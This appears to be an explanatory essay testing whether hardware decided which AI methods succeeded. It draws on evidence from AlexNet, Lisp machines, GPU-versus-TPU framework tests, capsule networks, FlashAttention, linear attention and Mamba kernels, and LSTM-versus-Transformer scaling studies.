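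The saving did not come entirely from the chips. Coates and colleagues linked their servers with InfiniBand, a much faster network than ordinary Ethernet. They also changed the neural network to suit the cards. Their first program for the network's main computation ran at 300 billion operations per second on cards capable of more than a trillion. They then arranged the neurons in blocks, with every neuron in a block receiving input from the same part of the image. This turned the work into ordinary matrix multiplication and raised the speed to between 700 and 900 billion. They compared one method on two kinds of hardware, so their result doesn't show whether another method would have done better.

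The larger network did worse than the smaller one on all three tests, despite having six times as many weights. Coates and colleagues concluded that they might need new algorithms to make use of networks that size. Graphics cards suited learning from unlabelled images about as well as they suited AlexNet, which learned from labelled ones. AlexNet's approach took over computer vision in the years that followed, so the difference in success must have come from something other than the chip.

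### Hardware built for symbolic AI

Symbolic AI was a rival to neural networks and had its own hardware. It represents knowledge as facts and rules that people write down, and draws conclusions from them by logic. Hooker describes it as the mainstream of AI research from the 1960s to the mid-1980s and argues that its popularity was partly due to how well it suited the languages Lisp and Prolog. But John McCarthy created Lisp in 1958 for AI research, so in that case the method came before the language.

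Computers designed for the method came later still. In the 1980s, companies such as Symbolics sold Lisp machines, workstations with circuits for running Lisp quickly. Japan's government started its Fifth Generation project in 1982 to develop parallel computers for logic programming. These machines did not help neural networks. In Zhang and colleagues' list of backpropagation speeds, the Symbolics 3600 was the slowest of twelve computers, at 35,000 connections per second, compared with 250,000 for a Sun 3.

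Symbolic AI declined even though it had specialised hardware in the 1980s, which suggests that hardware alone didn't decide which method won. By the end of the decade, cheaper general-purpose workstations ran Lisp about as fast as the specialised machines, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed. The Fifth Generation project produced working parallel computers but ended in the early 1990s without a commercial success. Symbolic AI arguably never had a lasting hardware advantage, since progress in ordinary processors overtook both its machines and the neural chips. But its programs didn't slow down when the Lisp machines disappeared, because they moved to workstations that kept getting faster. Symbolic AI more likely declined because people had to write the rules by hand, and no chip could make that much quicker.

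### Other explanations for 2012

AlexNet relied on a large new dataset, ImageNet, as well as on graphics cards. Before ImageNet, most labelled image collections had tens of thousands of pictures. A network with 60 million weights would have memorised a collection that small instead of learning general patterns, and AlexNet tended to do so even with 1.2 million images. To limit this, Krizhevsky and colleagues had to add shifted and mirrored copies of the images and use dropout, which switches off half of the neurons in some layers at random during training. The dataset therefore helps explain why nobody had this success in 2005, but not the gap between AlexNet and the runner-up, because the contest gave everyone the same training images.

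AlexNet also benefited from a better activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Older functions such as tanh flatten out for large inputs, which slows learning. In a test on a smaller network, ReLU reached the same error as tanh in a sixth as many training steps. If that ratio held for AlexNet, training it with tanh would have taken about a month. Training it on ordinary processors instead of graphics cards would have taken about seven months, if the 40-fold speedup reported by Cireşan and colleagues applied. Both estimates are rough because they use ratios from other networks, but they suggest that the cards mattered more than the activation function and that each made the other more useful. Krizhevsky and colleagues rank ReLU as more important than their two-card scheme, but that compares ReLU with adding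 a second card, not with using graphics cards at all.

Better starting weights seem to have mattered less. Many researchers in the late 2000s first trained each layer without labels to give the network a good starting point. Cireşan and colleagues set their record without this step. On a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 categories, Le and colleagues reached 15.8% accuracy with it and 13.6% without it, both above the previous best of 9.3%. The step made more of a difference on a version with 10,000 categories, where their network scored 16.1% without it, below the earlier record of 16.7%.

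The last rival explanation is that computing of every kind got cheaper. The Computer History Museum credits Moore's law with the revival of neural networks and gives no special role to graphics chips. In the 1980s, even the GF11, which had a suitable design, fell far short of what AlexNet needed. Training AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10^17 operations, which would have taken the GF11 about four years at the 3.8 billion operations per second it reached running NETtalk. The GF11's disks held 4.5 gigabytes, about a fiftieth of what the uncompressed training images take up. The dataset also depended on cheap computers, though not on graphics chips, because the photographs came from the web and people hired online labelled them.

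Cireşan and colleagues report that processor cores had become at least 20 times as fast since around 1998, when researchers first tested neural networks on MNIST, and that the graphics card added a further factor of 40. At the earlier pace, ordinary processors would have needed up to 15 more years to catch up, and perhaps longer, since clock speeds had already run into limits on power, as Raina and colleagues note. That is a fair estimate of the delay for a university group with one computer, but a company that could run 1,000 machines at once didn't have to wait.

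### Whether another method would have won

Le and colleagues' ImageNet result comes closest to testing whether neural networks needed graphics chips to outperform older methods of image recognition. Their neural network beat the best earlier method on the larger dataset while running on ordinary processors, which supposedly held neural networks back. This suggests that neural networks would have overtaken the older methods without graphics chips, at a much higher price and probably some years later. The comparison is uneven, however, because the neural network trained on 16,000 cores for three days, and no one ran the older method with that much computing power.

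Unequal computing power can also produce a reversal that looks like a hardware lottery. Convolutional networks held the record on MNIST until 2010, when Cireşan and colleagues trained a plain network on a graphics card and took the record. Two years later, a program made up of convolutional networks, by then also running on graphics cards, held the record with an error rate below 0.3%. The plain network led only while it had far more computing power than its rivals.

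The order of events supports the timing claim well. The methods existed by 1989, graphics cards later cut training runs from months to days, and record results followed within three years. The order of events gives much weaker support to the selection claim, because the competing methods never had comparable resources. Programmers had ported support vector machines, a leading rival of neural networks, to graphics cards by 2008, and Raina and colleagues ported sparse coding a year later. But nobody knows what either method would have achieved with the money and attention that neural networks received after 2012.

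## Experiments that run the same methods on different hardware

Researchers can't test how AI research in the 1990s would have gone with better chips, but they can time current methods on several kinds of hardware, or keep the chip and rewrite the software. Most of these experiments measure only speed. A method that does the same arithmetic learns equally well on any chip, apart from rounding errors, so a change of chip could alter the ranking of methods only by changing their speeds.

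### Moving functions from GPUs to TPUs

In *The Grand Illusion* (2023), Mince, Dinh and colleagues tested three widely used machine-learning frameworks: PyTorch, which began at Facebook, and Google's TensorFlow and JAX. A framework supplies ready-made functions, such as sorting or matrix multiplication, that should run on whatever chip the user has. Hooker was one of the paper's five authors.

The frameworks contain between 1,091 and 2,898 functions each. The team counted how often each function appears in a large collection of Python files from the code-sharing site GitHub. For each framework, they took the 20 most used functions, plus five at random from each tenth of the frequency ranking. After replacing or dropping functions that had no usable test, they were left with 63 to 65 per framework. They then ran the frameworks' own tests on a T4, a small GPU that Nvidia sold mainly for inference,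 and on a TPU v3-8, a board with four of Google's third-generation chips. They timed three runs of each test and stopped any test that took more than 15 minutes.

On the TPU, 44% of the PyTorch functions failed some or all of their tests, compared with 8% on the GPU. The TPU and GPU rates were 29% and 22% for TensorFlow, and 3% and 2% for JAX. PyTorch therefore failed less often than TensorFlow on the GPU but more often on the TPU. This reversal is between two software packages rather than two AI methods. The most common reason for failure was that nobody had written the function for that chip. Google built JAX around XLA, the compiler for its TPUs, while PyTorch's support for XLA came in a separate library. Popular functions did no better than obscure ones, since 46% of PyTorch's top 20 failed on the TPU. Failure rates on a newer GPU, the A100, were almost the same as on the T4.

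Speed varied even more. All 43 PyTorch functions that the team could time on both chips were slower on the TPU, and 81.4% of them were more than ten times slower. With JAX, about nine in ten functions ran faster on the TPU. Some operations appear in the results for two frameworks:

| Operation | Framework | GPU (milliseconds) | TPU (milliseconds) | TPU time ÷ GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the columns of a table | PyTorch | 0.20 | 725 | 3,609 |
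| Reverse the columns of a table | JAX | 64 | 12 | 0.18 |
| Sum | PyTorch | 0.08 | 24 | 285 |
| Sum | JAX | 63 | 18 | 0.29 |
| Singular value decomposition | TensorFlow | 0.93 | 113 | 121 |
| Singular value decomposition | JAX | 795 | 301 | 0.38 |

The tests differ between frameworks, so the times can't be compared across rows. But even for the same mathematics, which of the two chips is faster varies by framework, and the chip alone can't explain that.

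The ratios probably exaggerate how much a whole model would slow down. One PyTorch function in the sample took 279 times as long on the TPU, but it only checks whether two tables have the same shape. That takes almost no arithmetic, so the extra time must be overhead, such as moving data to the TPU or compiling the function. The three PyTorch functions that took more than 10 milliseconds on the GPU took only 1.5 to 14 times as long on the TPU. JAX's GPU times look odd too. A square root took 98 milliseconds, most of which was probably compilation. Mince and colleagues acknowledge that their short tests differ from training runs, in which the same functions run for a long time. Their results are good evidence of what a researcher first encounters on an unfamiliar chip, but weaker evidence of how fast a tuned model would run on it.

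The percentages are also old. The team tested PyTorch 1.12, and version 2.0 added a new compiler in 2023. But fast kernels still don't carry over easily between chips, even those of the same generation from the same company. *MpFA* (2026) explains that attention kernels for Nvidia's consumer Blackwell cards can't make full use of the data-centre version, which has an extra on-chip memory for the results of matrix multiplication. Engineers have to redesign the kernels around that memory.

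### Capsule networks

Capsule networks are Hooker's main example of an idea that accelerators handle badly. An ordinary convolutional network stores one number for each pattern at each position in an image. A capsule network instead stores a small vector or matrix whose entries are meant to describe an object's position, size and angle. A step called routing then determines how much each capsule contributes to each capsule in the next layer.

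In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, Google researchers Barham and Isard (2019) argued that frameworks relied on a few large, inflexible kernels, which made new ideas hard to try. They had run into the problem while working on capsule networks. Ordinary convolution reduces to one large matrix multiplication, for which frameworks have highly tuned kernels. Capsule convolution multiplies many small matrices, and the frameworks had no kernel for that.

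Barham and Isard also tried compilers that generate kernels automatically. In one test on an ordinary convolution, a compiler searched for an hour and still produced a kernel eight times slower than it should have been. The fastest practical way to run capsules was to build the operation from the frameworks' existing functions, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary.

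A later experiment showed that much of this was a software problem. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *How to Accelerate Capsule Convolutions in Capsule Networks*, rearranged the data so that an existing Nvidia routine could multiply the small matrices in large batches. This made a forward and backward pass through a five-layer capsule network more than four times as fast on the same GPU, cutting the time from 2,220 to 510 milliseconds.

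Speed may not have been capsule networks' main weakness, though. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) trained 121 versions of the standard design on small images. The routing is supposed to build a different hierarchy of parts and wholes for each image, but it hardly changed from image to image. Many capsules also became inactive because the error signal that adjusts them faded during training. In one network with 16 capsules per layer, only about six were still active in the fourth layer. The best capsule model they could find classified 60% of ImageNet photographs correctly, roughly AlexNet's level in 2012, while the best models of other kinds were above 90%.

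Capsules would pass the ranking test only if they beat convolutional networks on some other chip, and these results make that unlikely for the standard design. Slow experiments may have kept people from finding a better design, but the same could be said of almost any abandoned idea.

### Savings that a chip can't use

Unstructured pruning, which removes a network's least important weights wherever they are, leaves the zeros too scattered for a GPU to skip. Suppose 90% of the weights have been removed at random positions, and the chip multiplies matrices in blocks of 16 by 16. It can skip a block only if all 256 weights in it are zero. The chance of that is 0.9^256, or about two in a trillion, so the chip does practically all the original work. Even with 99% of the weights removed, only about 8% of the blocks can be skipped.

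Pruning also saves less memory than it seems to, because each remaining weight has to be stored with its position. If a weight takes 16 bits and its position another 16, removing half of the weights saves no memory. An ordinary processor that handles weights one at a time can skip every removed weight, so a heavily pruned network might be worth using there but not on a GPU.

The computation attention needs grows with the square of the text's length, and around 2020 researchers proposed many approximations for which it grows more slowly. Reformer sorts similar tokens into groups by hashing, a quick way of assigning labels, and compares tokens only within a group. Routing Transformer forms its groups by clustering. *Not All Attention Is Equal* points out that the hashing or clustering itself takes computation, which offsets much of the saving. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022)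 adds that many approximations turned out no faster than ordinary attention because their designers had counted operations and ignored memory traffic. Its own method computes the same attention with less memory traffic.

### How FlashAttention works

Attention starts from three tables with one row per token: the queries Q, the keys K and the values V. For a text of N tokens, with d numbers in each row, the standard program computes

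S = Q·Kᵀ, then P = softmax(S), then O = P·V

S holds a score for every pair of tokens. Softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials in its row, so each row of P adds up to 1. The output O is an average of the values, weighted by P.

The problem is that S and P are large, with N rows and N columns each. In one of the tests by Dao and colleagues, N was 1,024 and d was 64, so S had 16 times as many entries as Q. With 16 copies of attention per layer and a batch of 64 texts, S takes up about 2.1 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers. The standard program writes S to main memory, reads it back for the softmax, then writes P and reads that back too.

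FlashAttention never stores S or P in main memory. It loads a block of K and V into the small on-chip memory and goes through Q one block at a time. For each pair of blocks, it computes a tile of scores, takes their exponentials, multiplies them by the block of V, and adds the result to a partial output.

Softmax seems to rule this out, because it divides by the sum of a whole row and the chip has seen only part of the row. FlashAttention gets round this by keeping two numbers for each row: the largest score so far, m, and the sum so far, ℓ, measured relative to m. When a new block arrives with its own maximum m′ and sum ℓ′, the program updates them to

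m_new = max(m, m′)

ℓ_new = e^(m − m_new)·ℓ + e^(m′ − m_new)·ℓ′

and rescales the partial output to match. Take a row with the scores 1 and 2 in the first block and 4 and 3 in the second. The first block gives m = 2 and ℓ = e^(−1) + 1 = 1.368. The second gives m′ = 4 and ℓ′ = 1.368. Combining them gives e^(−2) × 1.368 + 1.368 = 1.553, which is exactly the sum for all four scores at once. The result is therefore the same as in standard attention, apart from rounding.

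Training needs P a second time, when the chip works backward through the network. FlashAttention recomputes it from Q, K and the two stored numbers because that is faster than fetching it from memory. On an A100, this raised the number of operations by 13%, from 66.6 to 75.2 billion, but cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes. The running time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, which is almost six times as fast.

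The gain for a whole model is smaller, since attention is only part of the computation. Training a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on eight A100s took 2.7 days, compared with 4.7 days using Nvidia's own software, and produced an equally good model. Training it on texts four times as long took 3.6 days and produced a better model.

FlashAttention changed which kinds of attention looked worth using. Dao and colleagues compared it with six methods that approximate attention, on tasks with inputs of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens.

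| Method | Speed relative to standard attention | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 1.0 | 59.3% |
| Reformer | 1.3 | 57.6% |
| Local attention | 1.7 | 56.0% |
| Smyrf | 1.7 | 57.9% |
| Performer | 1.8 | 58.9% |
| Linear attention | 2.3 | 59.6% |
| Linformer | 2.5 | 54.9% |
| FlashAttention | 2.4 | 59.8% |
| Block-sparse FlashAttention | 2.8 | 59.6% |

All six approximations are faster than the standard program. Only Linformer is faster than FlashAttention, by a small margin, and it is five points less accurate. The chip and the mathematics stayed the same, so a better kernel alone reversed most of the ranking by speed. Standard attention and FlashAttention compute the same thing, so the half-point difference in their accuracy is noise. Linear attention is just as accurate on these tasks.

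The comparison is a little unfair to the approximations, which ran on their original code, written with less care to limit memory traffic. The last row of the table shows an approximation written with that care, block-sparse FlashAttention. It skips whole blocks of token pairs, which are easy for the chip to leave out, and its running time falls in proportion to the number of blocks skipped.

### Rewriting recurrence as matrix multiplication

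Linear attention, one of the approximations in that test, has since become part of some of the largest open models. It leaves out the exponential in the softmax, and without it the model can add up keys and values as it goes. In its simplest form, each token updates a table S of d by d numbers (not the table of scores above), called the state, and reads its output from it:

S(t) = S(t−1) + k(t)·v(t)ᵀ

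o(t) = q(t)ᵀ·S(t)

The state stays the same size however long the text gets, so there is no growing KV cache. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) explains that, as a result, the model can no longer look up an individual earlier token. State-space models also carry a state from token to token, but their designers derived the rule for updating it from the mathematics of systems that change over time.

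Run one token at a time, this has the LSTM's problem, because each step waits for the one before. But the update contains no function that bends the result, so the chip can process a chunk of tokens together. If Q, K and V now hold the rows for one chunk, and S is the state at its start, then

O = Q·S + mask(Q·Kᵀ)·V

S_new = S + Kᵀ·V

where the mask sets to zero every score that would let a token look at a later one. Everything here is matrix multiplication. With chunks of 64 tokens, a text of 4,096 tokens needs 64 steps in sequence instead of 4,096. With d = 128, the chunked version does half as many operations again as the token-by-token version, and it is still much faster on a chip with matrix units.

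Adapting a method to hardware can require changing the method itself, as happened with Mamba, a state-space model that Albert Gu and Tri Dao released in 2023. Each token in Mamba controls how quickly the different parts of the state fade. Processing the sequence in chunks didn't work well with that flexibility, so Mamba merged its updates in pairs and made little use of the hardware's matrix units. In Mamba-2, a year later, Dao and Gu made all the entries in one part of the state fade at the same rate. This turned most of the computation into matrix multiplication, which made the core layer two to eight times as fast, by their measurements, and made a larger state practical.

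Recent models mix these layers with full attention. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, use three layers of linear attention for every layer of full attention. Their linear layers use the delta rule, which removes what the state already holds for a key before storing a new value for it. Tan and colleagues at Alibaba reviewed 59 model releases up to September 2026 and found that such hybrids were becoming more common. They also found that the strongest open models still keep some way of looking up individual tokens, which suggests that linear attention hasn't matched full attention in quality.

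### Hybrid models on Huawei's chips

Engineers developed the fast chunked kernels for GPUs. In *Empowering Hybrid Attention Models on NPUs*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested hybrids on a very different chip, Huawei's Ascend 310P. It is a low-power accelerator with ten cores, for use outside data centres. They gave the 2-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5 a prompt of 4,096 tokens. A linear attention layer did 8.7 times fewer operations than a full attention layer but took three times as long. The linear layer used at most 0.41% of the matrix units' capacity, while full attention used up to 29%.

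The GPU method spreads the chunks of a text over many cores, which pass intermediate results to one another through main memory. While some tasks wait for memory, a GPU runs others from the thousands it keeps ready. The Ascend can't do that, and memory access took up 56% of the time in its linear layers. Its on-chip memory was also too small for all the intermediate results. Its matrix and vector units need the same data in different arrangements, so the chip spent much of its time converting between the two.

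Zhang and colleagues then rewrote the software without changing the method. Models split attention into independent parts called heads, and the new program runs each head on one core, which keeps the intermediate results on the chip. It also reorders the operations so that the chip uses each result soon after computing it, and converts data only where that saves time overall. At 4,096 tokens, the new kernels were 12 to 19 times as fast as the chip's existing software and about 5 to 8 times as fast as a direct translation of the leading GPU kernels. The Qwen3.5 models answered whole requests 1.6 to 2 times as fast, with nearly the same scores on two question-answering tests.

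The speed results come close to a real case for the ranking test. On an A100 in 2022, a simpler kind of linear attention was about as fast as FlashAttention, while on the Ascend, full attention was three times as fast as linear attention. But much of that gap came from the software. The linear layers had taken about three-quarters of the time to process a prompt, so doubling the overall speed means they became roughly three times as fast. That would be about enough to match full attention at 4,096 tokens. Linear attention could be faster on longer texts, because its computation grows more slowly with length. The comparison also covers only prefill. During decode, linear attention benefits from its small state, which at 4,096 tokens took up an eighth as much memory per layer as the KV cache.

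### What a rewrite costs

Capsules, full attention and linear attention each ran several times faster on an unchanged chip after someone rewrote the code to suit it. A bad first result on a GPU or TPU is therefore poor evidence that the hardware rules out a method. This weakens the strongest reading of Hooker's argument.

But the rewriting takes work. The Ascend system took about 13,000 lines of code, and Dao and colleagues warn that every new form of attention needs its own kernel, which may not transfer to another type of GPU. People do this work for methods that already look promising, but a method may need the kernel to look promising in the first place. Hooker's definition of the lottery includes software, so this problem is evidence for the lottery. The cases here are also a biased sample, because a method that nobody rewrote has no speedup to report.

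Rewriting a method for different hardware can't always preserve the method. Linear attention and Mamba carry a running summary, as the LSTM does, but they omit the function that makes each LSTM step wait for the previous one. Recurrence thus returned to large language models in a form that matrix units can run.

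## Scaling experiments: whether the best method depends on the amount of compute

Better chips can also change which method works best by letting researchers train with more operations. The method that learns best with few operations may not be the one that learns best with many. Researchers can test this by training methods with many different amounts of compute and comparing the results per operation. This comparison leaves out how fast each method runs on the chip.

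### More computation or different chips

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton argues that general methods able to use growing computing power eventually outperform other methods by a large margin. Sutton writes that most researchers have worked as if computing power were constant, in which case the main way to improve a program would be to build in what people know about the problem. This does help at first, but as computing gets cheaper, programs that rely on search or learning overtake those with built-in knowledge. In 1997 a chess program beat the world champion mainly by searching deeply through possible moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Sutton describes similar reversals in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

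Sutton focuses on how much computing people can afford, while Hooker focuses on which kinds of calculation a chip does efficiently. If Sutton is right, search and learning would have outperformed other methods on other chips too, if computing became cheap enough. Hooker's argument implies that a different kind of chip could have favoured a different method, even with the same number of operations per dollar. Both can be right, because a method can use growing computing power only if it runs well on the chips that are getting cheaper. Sutton himself mentions that the chess program ran on special hardware.

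"The Bitter Lesson" compares learning with built-in human knowledge, and it contains no measurements. It gives no way to predict which of two learning methods will gain more from extra computing power, so that has to be tested by experiment.

### Small Transformers and small LSTMs

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained Transformers with about 1.6 million to 29 million weights and LSTMs with about 1.6 million to 20.5 million on the same collection of web text. They measured each model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token. They compared methods by compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the operations needed to reach the same loss, so a method with a gain of 2 needs half as many operations.

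They first took a Transformer with 3.6 million weights and swapped single components for alternatives, mostly older ones. A newer activation function gave a gain of 1.17, and a newer way of marking each token's position gave 1.44. Changing where the network rescales its numbers gave 1.87, and changing how it rescales them gave 1.09. AdamW, a newer procedure for adjusting the weights, gave a gain of 1.67 over a simpler one. Different schedules for shrinking the adjustments during training made a difference of less than 5%.

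If the separate gains multiplied, including the one from replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer, a modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM. The measured figure was 7.9. Four changes made to the Transformer after 2017 would together improve efficiency 3.55 times, but the measured improvement was 1.33 times. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might do worse than it did in a Model T. The older components worked better with one another than they do in a modern network, so testing them one at a time exaggerates each improvement's contribution.

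As compute grew, loss fell much faster for the Transformer than for the LSTM, while the changes to the Transformer made little difference to this rate. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as many operations as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as many to reach a loss of 4.4.

### Why the gain grows with compute

No model can predict text perfectly, so loss has a floor, which Gundlach and colleagues put at 1.9. The part above the floor shrinks as a power of compute. Suppose it is a·C^(−α) for the old method after C operations, and b·K^(−β) for the new method after K operations. The two methods do equally well when

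a·C^(−α) = b·K^(−β)

Solving for K gives the operations that the new method needs:

K = (b/a)^(1/β) · C^(α/β)

The compute-equivalent gain is C/K, so

gain = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

If the two exponents are equal, C cancels and the gain is the same at every budget. If β is larger than α, the new method's loss falls faster as C increases, so the gain grows with C even without further invention.

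The fitted values are a = 39.7 and α = 0.067 for the LSTM, and b = 86.2 and β = 0.093 for the modern Transformer. After 10^17 operations, the LSTM's loss is 39.7 × 10^(−1.139), or 2.88, above the floor. The Transformer reaches the same loss with 7.4 × 10^15 operations, so the gain is about 14. In general the gain is 0.00024 × C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in C.

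| Operations used by the LSTM | Loss above the floor | Operations the Transformer needs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 3.36 | 1.4 × 10^15 | 7 |
| 10^17 | 2.88 | 7.4 × 10^15 | 14 |
| 10^20 | 1.81 | 1.1 × 10^18 | 94 |
| 10^22 | 1.33 | 3.0 × 10^19 | 340 |

Only the first two rows are close to what Gundlach and colleagues tested. The formula also predicts that the LSTM does better below about 10^13 operations, which an H100 can do in a hundredth of a second. That is well outside the range of the fit, but *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) also cites experiments in which LSTMs were more efficient than Transformers at small scales. Which method is better may therefore depend on the amount of compute, but the switch would come at an amount too small to matter in practice.

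### Dividing compute between weights and text

The other change whose gain depended heavily on scale was a correction to how developers split compute between adding weights to a model and training it on more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any extra compute to add weights. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that weights and text should grow in equal proportion, and trained a model called Chinchilla on that basis. Later researchers found that the two results differed because Kaplan and colleagues had used small models, left some weights out of their count, and kept the warm-up period the same length in every run.

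Gundlach and colleagues calculated the effect of this correction rather than measuring it by training models. They assumed that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for loss was correct and worked out how much extra compute the older advice would require. With 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their formulas for the older advice give a model with about 50 billion weights trained on 43 billion tokens. The newer formulas give 5.8 billion weights and about 370 billion tokens for the same compute, and a model sized by them could match the older model's loss with 3.7 times less compute. This factor is only about 1.2 at 10^20 operations and rises to about 18 at 10^24. These figures assume that developers followed the 2020 advice, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

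Gundlach and colleagues take 1.3 × 10^22 operations as the typical budget of a notable model in 2023. In the latest revision of their paper, replacing the LSTM with a Transformer sized by the 2020 advice gives a gain of 352 at that budget, and correcting the sizes gives a further factor of 3.7. All other changes together give a factor of 2.6, including a factor of 2 for mixtures of experts taken from other papers. The total gain is about 3,360. Because gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare shares on a logarithmic scale, where the two scale-dependent changes, the Transformer and the corrected sizes, make up 88% of the total. With 10^16 operations, the total gain could be as low as 20.

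These figures follow only if the budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations is the Transformer's. An LSTM would then need over a thousand times as much compute to match a 2017-type Transformer. If the LSTM had the 2023 budget and a Transformer had to match it, the same fitted curves would give a gain of only about 230 times.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with more compute each year. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but their efficiency relative to ordinary Transformers stays constant at a factor of 2.

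### What this means for the ranking test

Gundlach and colleagues measure compute in operations rather than hours, so the Transformer's lead in their experiments can't come from running faster on GPUs. It does also run faster on them, because an LSTM has to process tokens in order, but it would still perform better on a chip that did the same number of operations per second for both methods.

To reverse the ranking, a chip would have to run the LSTM's operations faster than the Transformer's by a factor greater than the compute-equivalent gain. That gain is about 14 for an LSTM trained with 10^17 operations and more than a thousand for an LSTM that has to match a Transformer from 2023. A chip built for recurrent networks might conceivably have made LSTMs the better choice for small models, but it is hard to imagine one that could do so for large models.

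Defenders of the hardware lottery can reply that parallel chips made the large compute budgets practical. If researchers had been limited to processors that do one thing at a time, training runs would have stayed small. The Transformer's lead might then have been sevenfold instead of a thousandfold, and people might have taken longer to notice it. Ho and colleagues similarly note that their estimate may understate the Transformer's value if its design also made it easier to use more compute. The reply is a good argument that parallel hardware affected when the Transformer succeeded and by how much. It is a weaker argument that the LSTM would otherwise have won, because even a sevenfold lead favors the Transformer.

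### The long extrapolation

The largest LSTM runs used roughly 10^17 operations, and the 2023 budget is about 100,000 times as large. Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 estimate, writes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that the argument about scale is persuasive but the extrapolation is "heroic", because gains could depend on scale differently at larger scales.

Small errors in the exponents have large effects when extrapolated that far. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents by 25% in either direction while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed. The total gain then ranged from 485 to 35,860, although the two scale-dependent changes made up most of it throughout. The total also differs between versions of the paper. The abstract presented at the 2026 ICML conference gives 6,930 for the same period,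 and the first version of the paper gave more than 20,000, for a larger budget from 2025. The experiments are good evidence that the Transformer's lead grows with compute over the range tested, but the size of that lead at modern budgets remains very uncertain.

### The choice of LSTM

The result could also depend on which LSTM the Transformer was compared with. Gundlach and colleagues used a plain single-layer LSTM of a kind available before the Transformer. They checked that two layers did worse and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. They also turned off dropout because it had made the LSTM worse. But they found very little earlier research on how to scale LSTMs, and they acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap. Training also propagated the LSTM's errors back through only 32 tokens, while the Transformer could use all 128 tokens of each text. Researchers have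 also spent years tuning Transformers on GPUs, so hardware may have influenced even a comparison that counts only operations.

More recent recurrent designs do much better. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared Transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM that can process a text in parallel during training. The study used 672 training runs, with models of 80 million to 7 billion weights and compute budgets of up to 8.5 × 10^22 operations. For the same number of operations, xLSTM had the lower loss across the whole range of budgets, which spans almost five orders of magnitude. It uses less computation to relate tokens to one another, so a larger network can be trained with the same number of operations. Several of the researchers work at NXAI, the company that publishes the code. The Transformers in the comparison did not use mixtures of experts, which many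 leading models now use.

At Apple, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, found a way to train an LSTM in parallel without removing the function that normally makes each step wait. Their program guesses the running summaries for all tokens at once. It then checks how far each guess is from the value that the previous one implies, and corrects them all together. Three rounds of correction were enough, and the method ran up to 665 times as fast as going through the text step by step. They trained models with about 7 billion weights and measured perplexity, for which lower is better:

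| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 8.62 |
| Adapted LSTM | 9.16 |
| Transformer | 9.55 |

Danieli and colleagues changed the LSTM from its 1990s design. To reduce the compute needed for the corrections, they stopped the different parts of the running summary from influencing one another within a step. They also placed the LSTM inside a modern network with components from the Transformer and Mamba. The Transformer also beat this LSTM on some tests, including WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to (61.5% against 57.7%).

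These results suggest that old LSTMs scale badly, but that recurrent networks in general need not. They also make the hardware lottery somewhat more plausible. The Transformer could already use parallel chips well in 2017, and the recurrent designs that now match it per operation came years later. Researchers might have found those designs sooner if they had had chips that suited recurrence. But nobody knows whether they would have, and the need to run well on GPUs partly shaped both redesigns.

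### The estimate of 22,000

Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain an estimate by Ho and colleagues of the gain from better methods. Ho and colleagues ran no controlled experiments. They collected published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula in which loss depends on the number of weights, the amount of training text and the year. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extending that rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain.

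Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation and note that no comparison in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain. They also warn that some methods work better or worse at larger scales, which their formula does not capture. They estimate a 7.2-fold gain for the Transformer alone, with a range from 3.3 to 45.7. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a 77-fold gain at 2017 budgets and compare it with a figure of 60. That figure comes from an older translation experiment by Hernandez and Brown, but Gundlach and colleagues attribute it to Ho and colleagues, who only cite it.

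Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, also points out that the formula ignores differences in the quality of laboratories' methods in a given year. A laboratory may decide how much compute to use after seeing how well its methods work. If laboratories with better methods use less data because they don't need as much, the formula underestimates the value of data and attributes too much improvement to the passage of time. If they use more, the error goes the other way. In one of Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated as 93% in the first case and 16.5% in the second.

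Whitfill's evidence that the estimate is too high comes from the exponent for data, which measures how fast loss falls as the training text grows. This exponent is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to the exponent, so Whitfill suggests as a first pass that the rate may be overstated about nine times. Applied literally, this correction would lengthen the halving time from 8 months to 6 years and shrink the nine-year gain from a factor of 22,000 to a factor of about 3. But the two exponents could differ for other reasons, and Whitfill does not treat the correction as settled.

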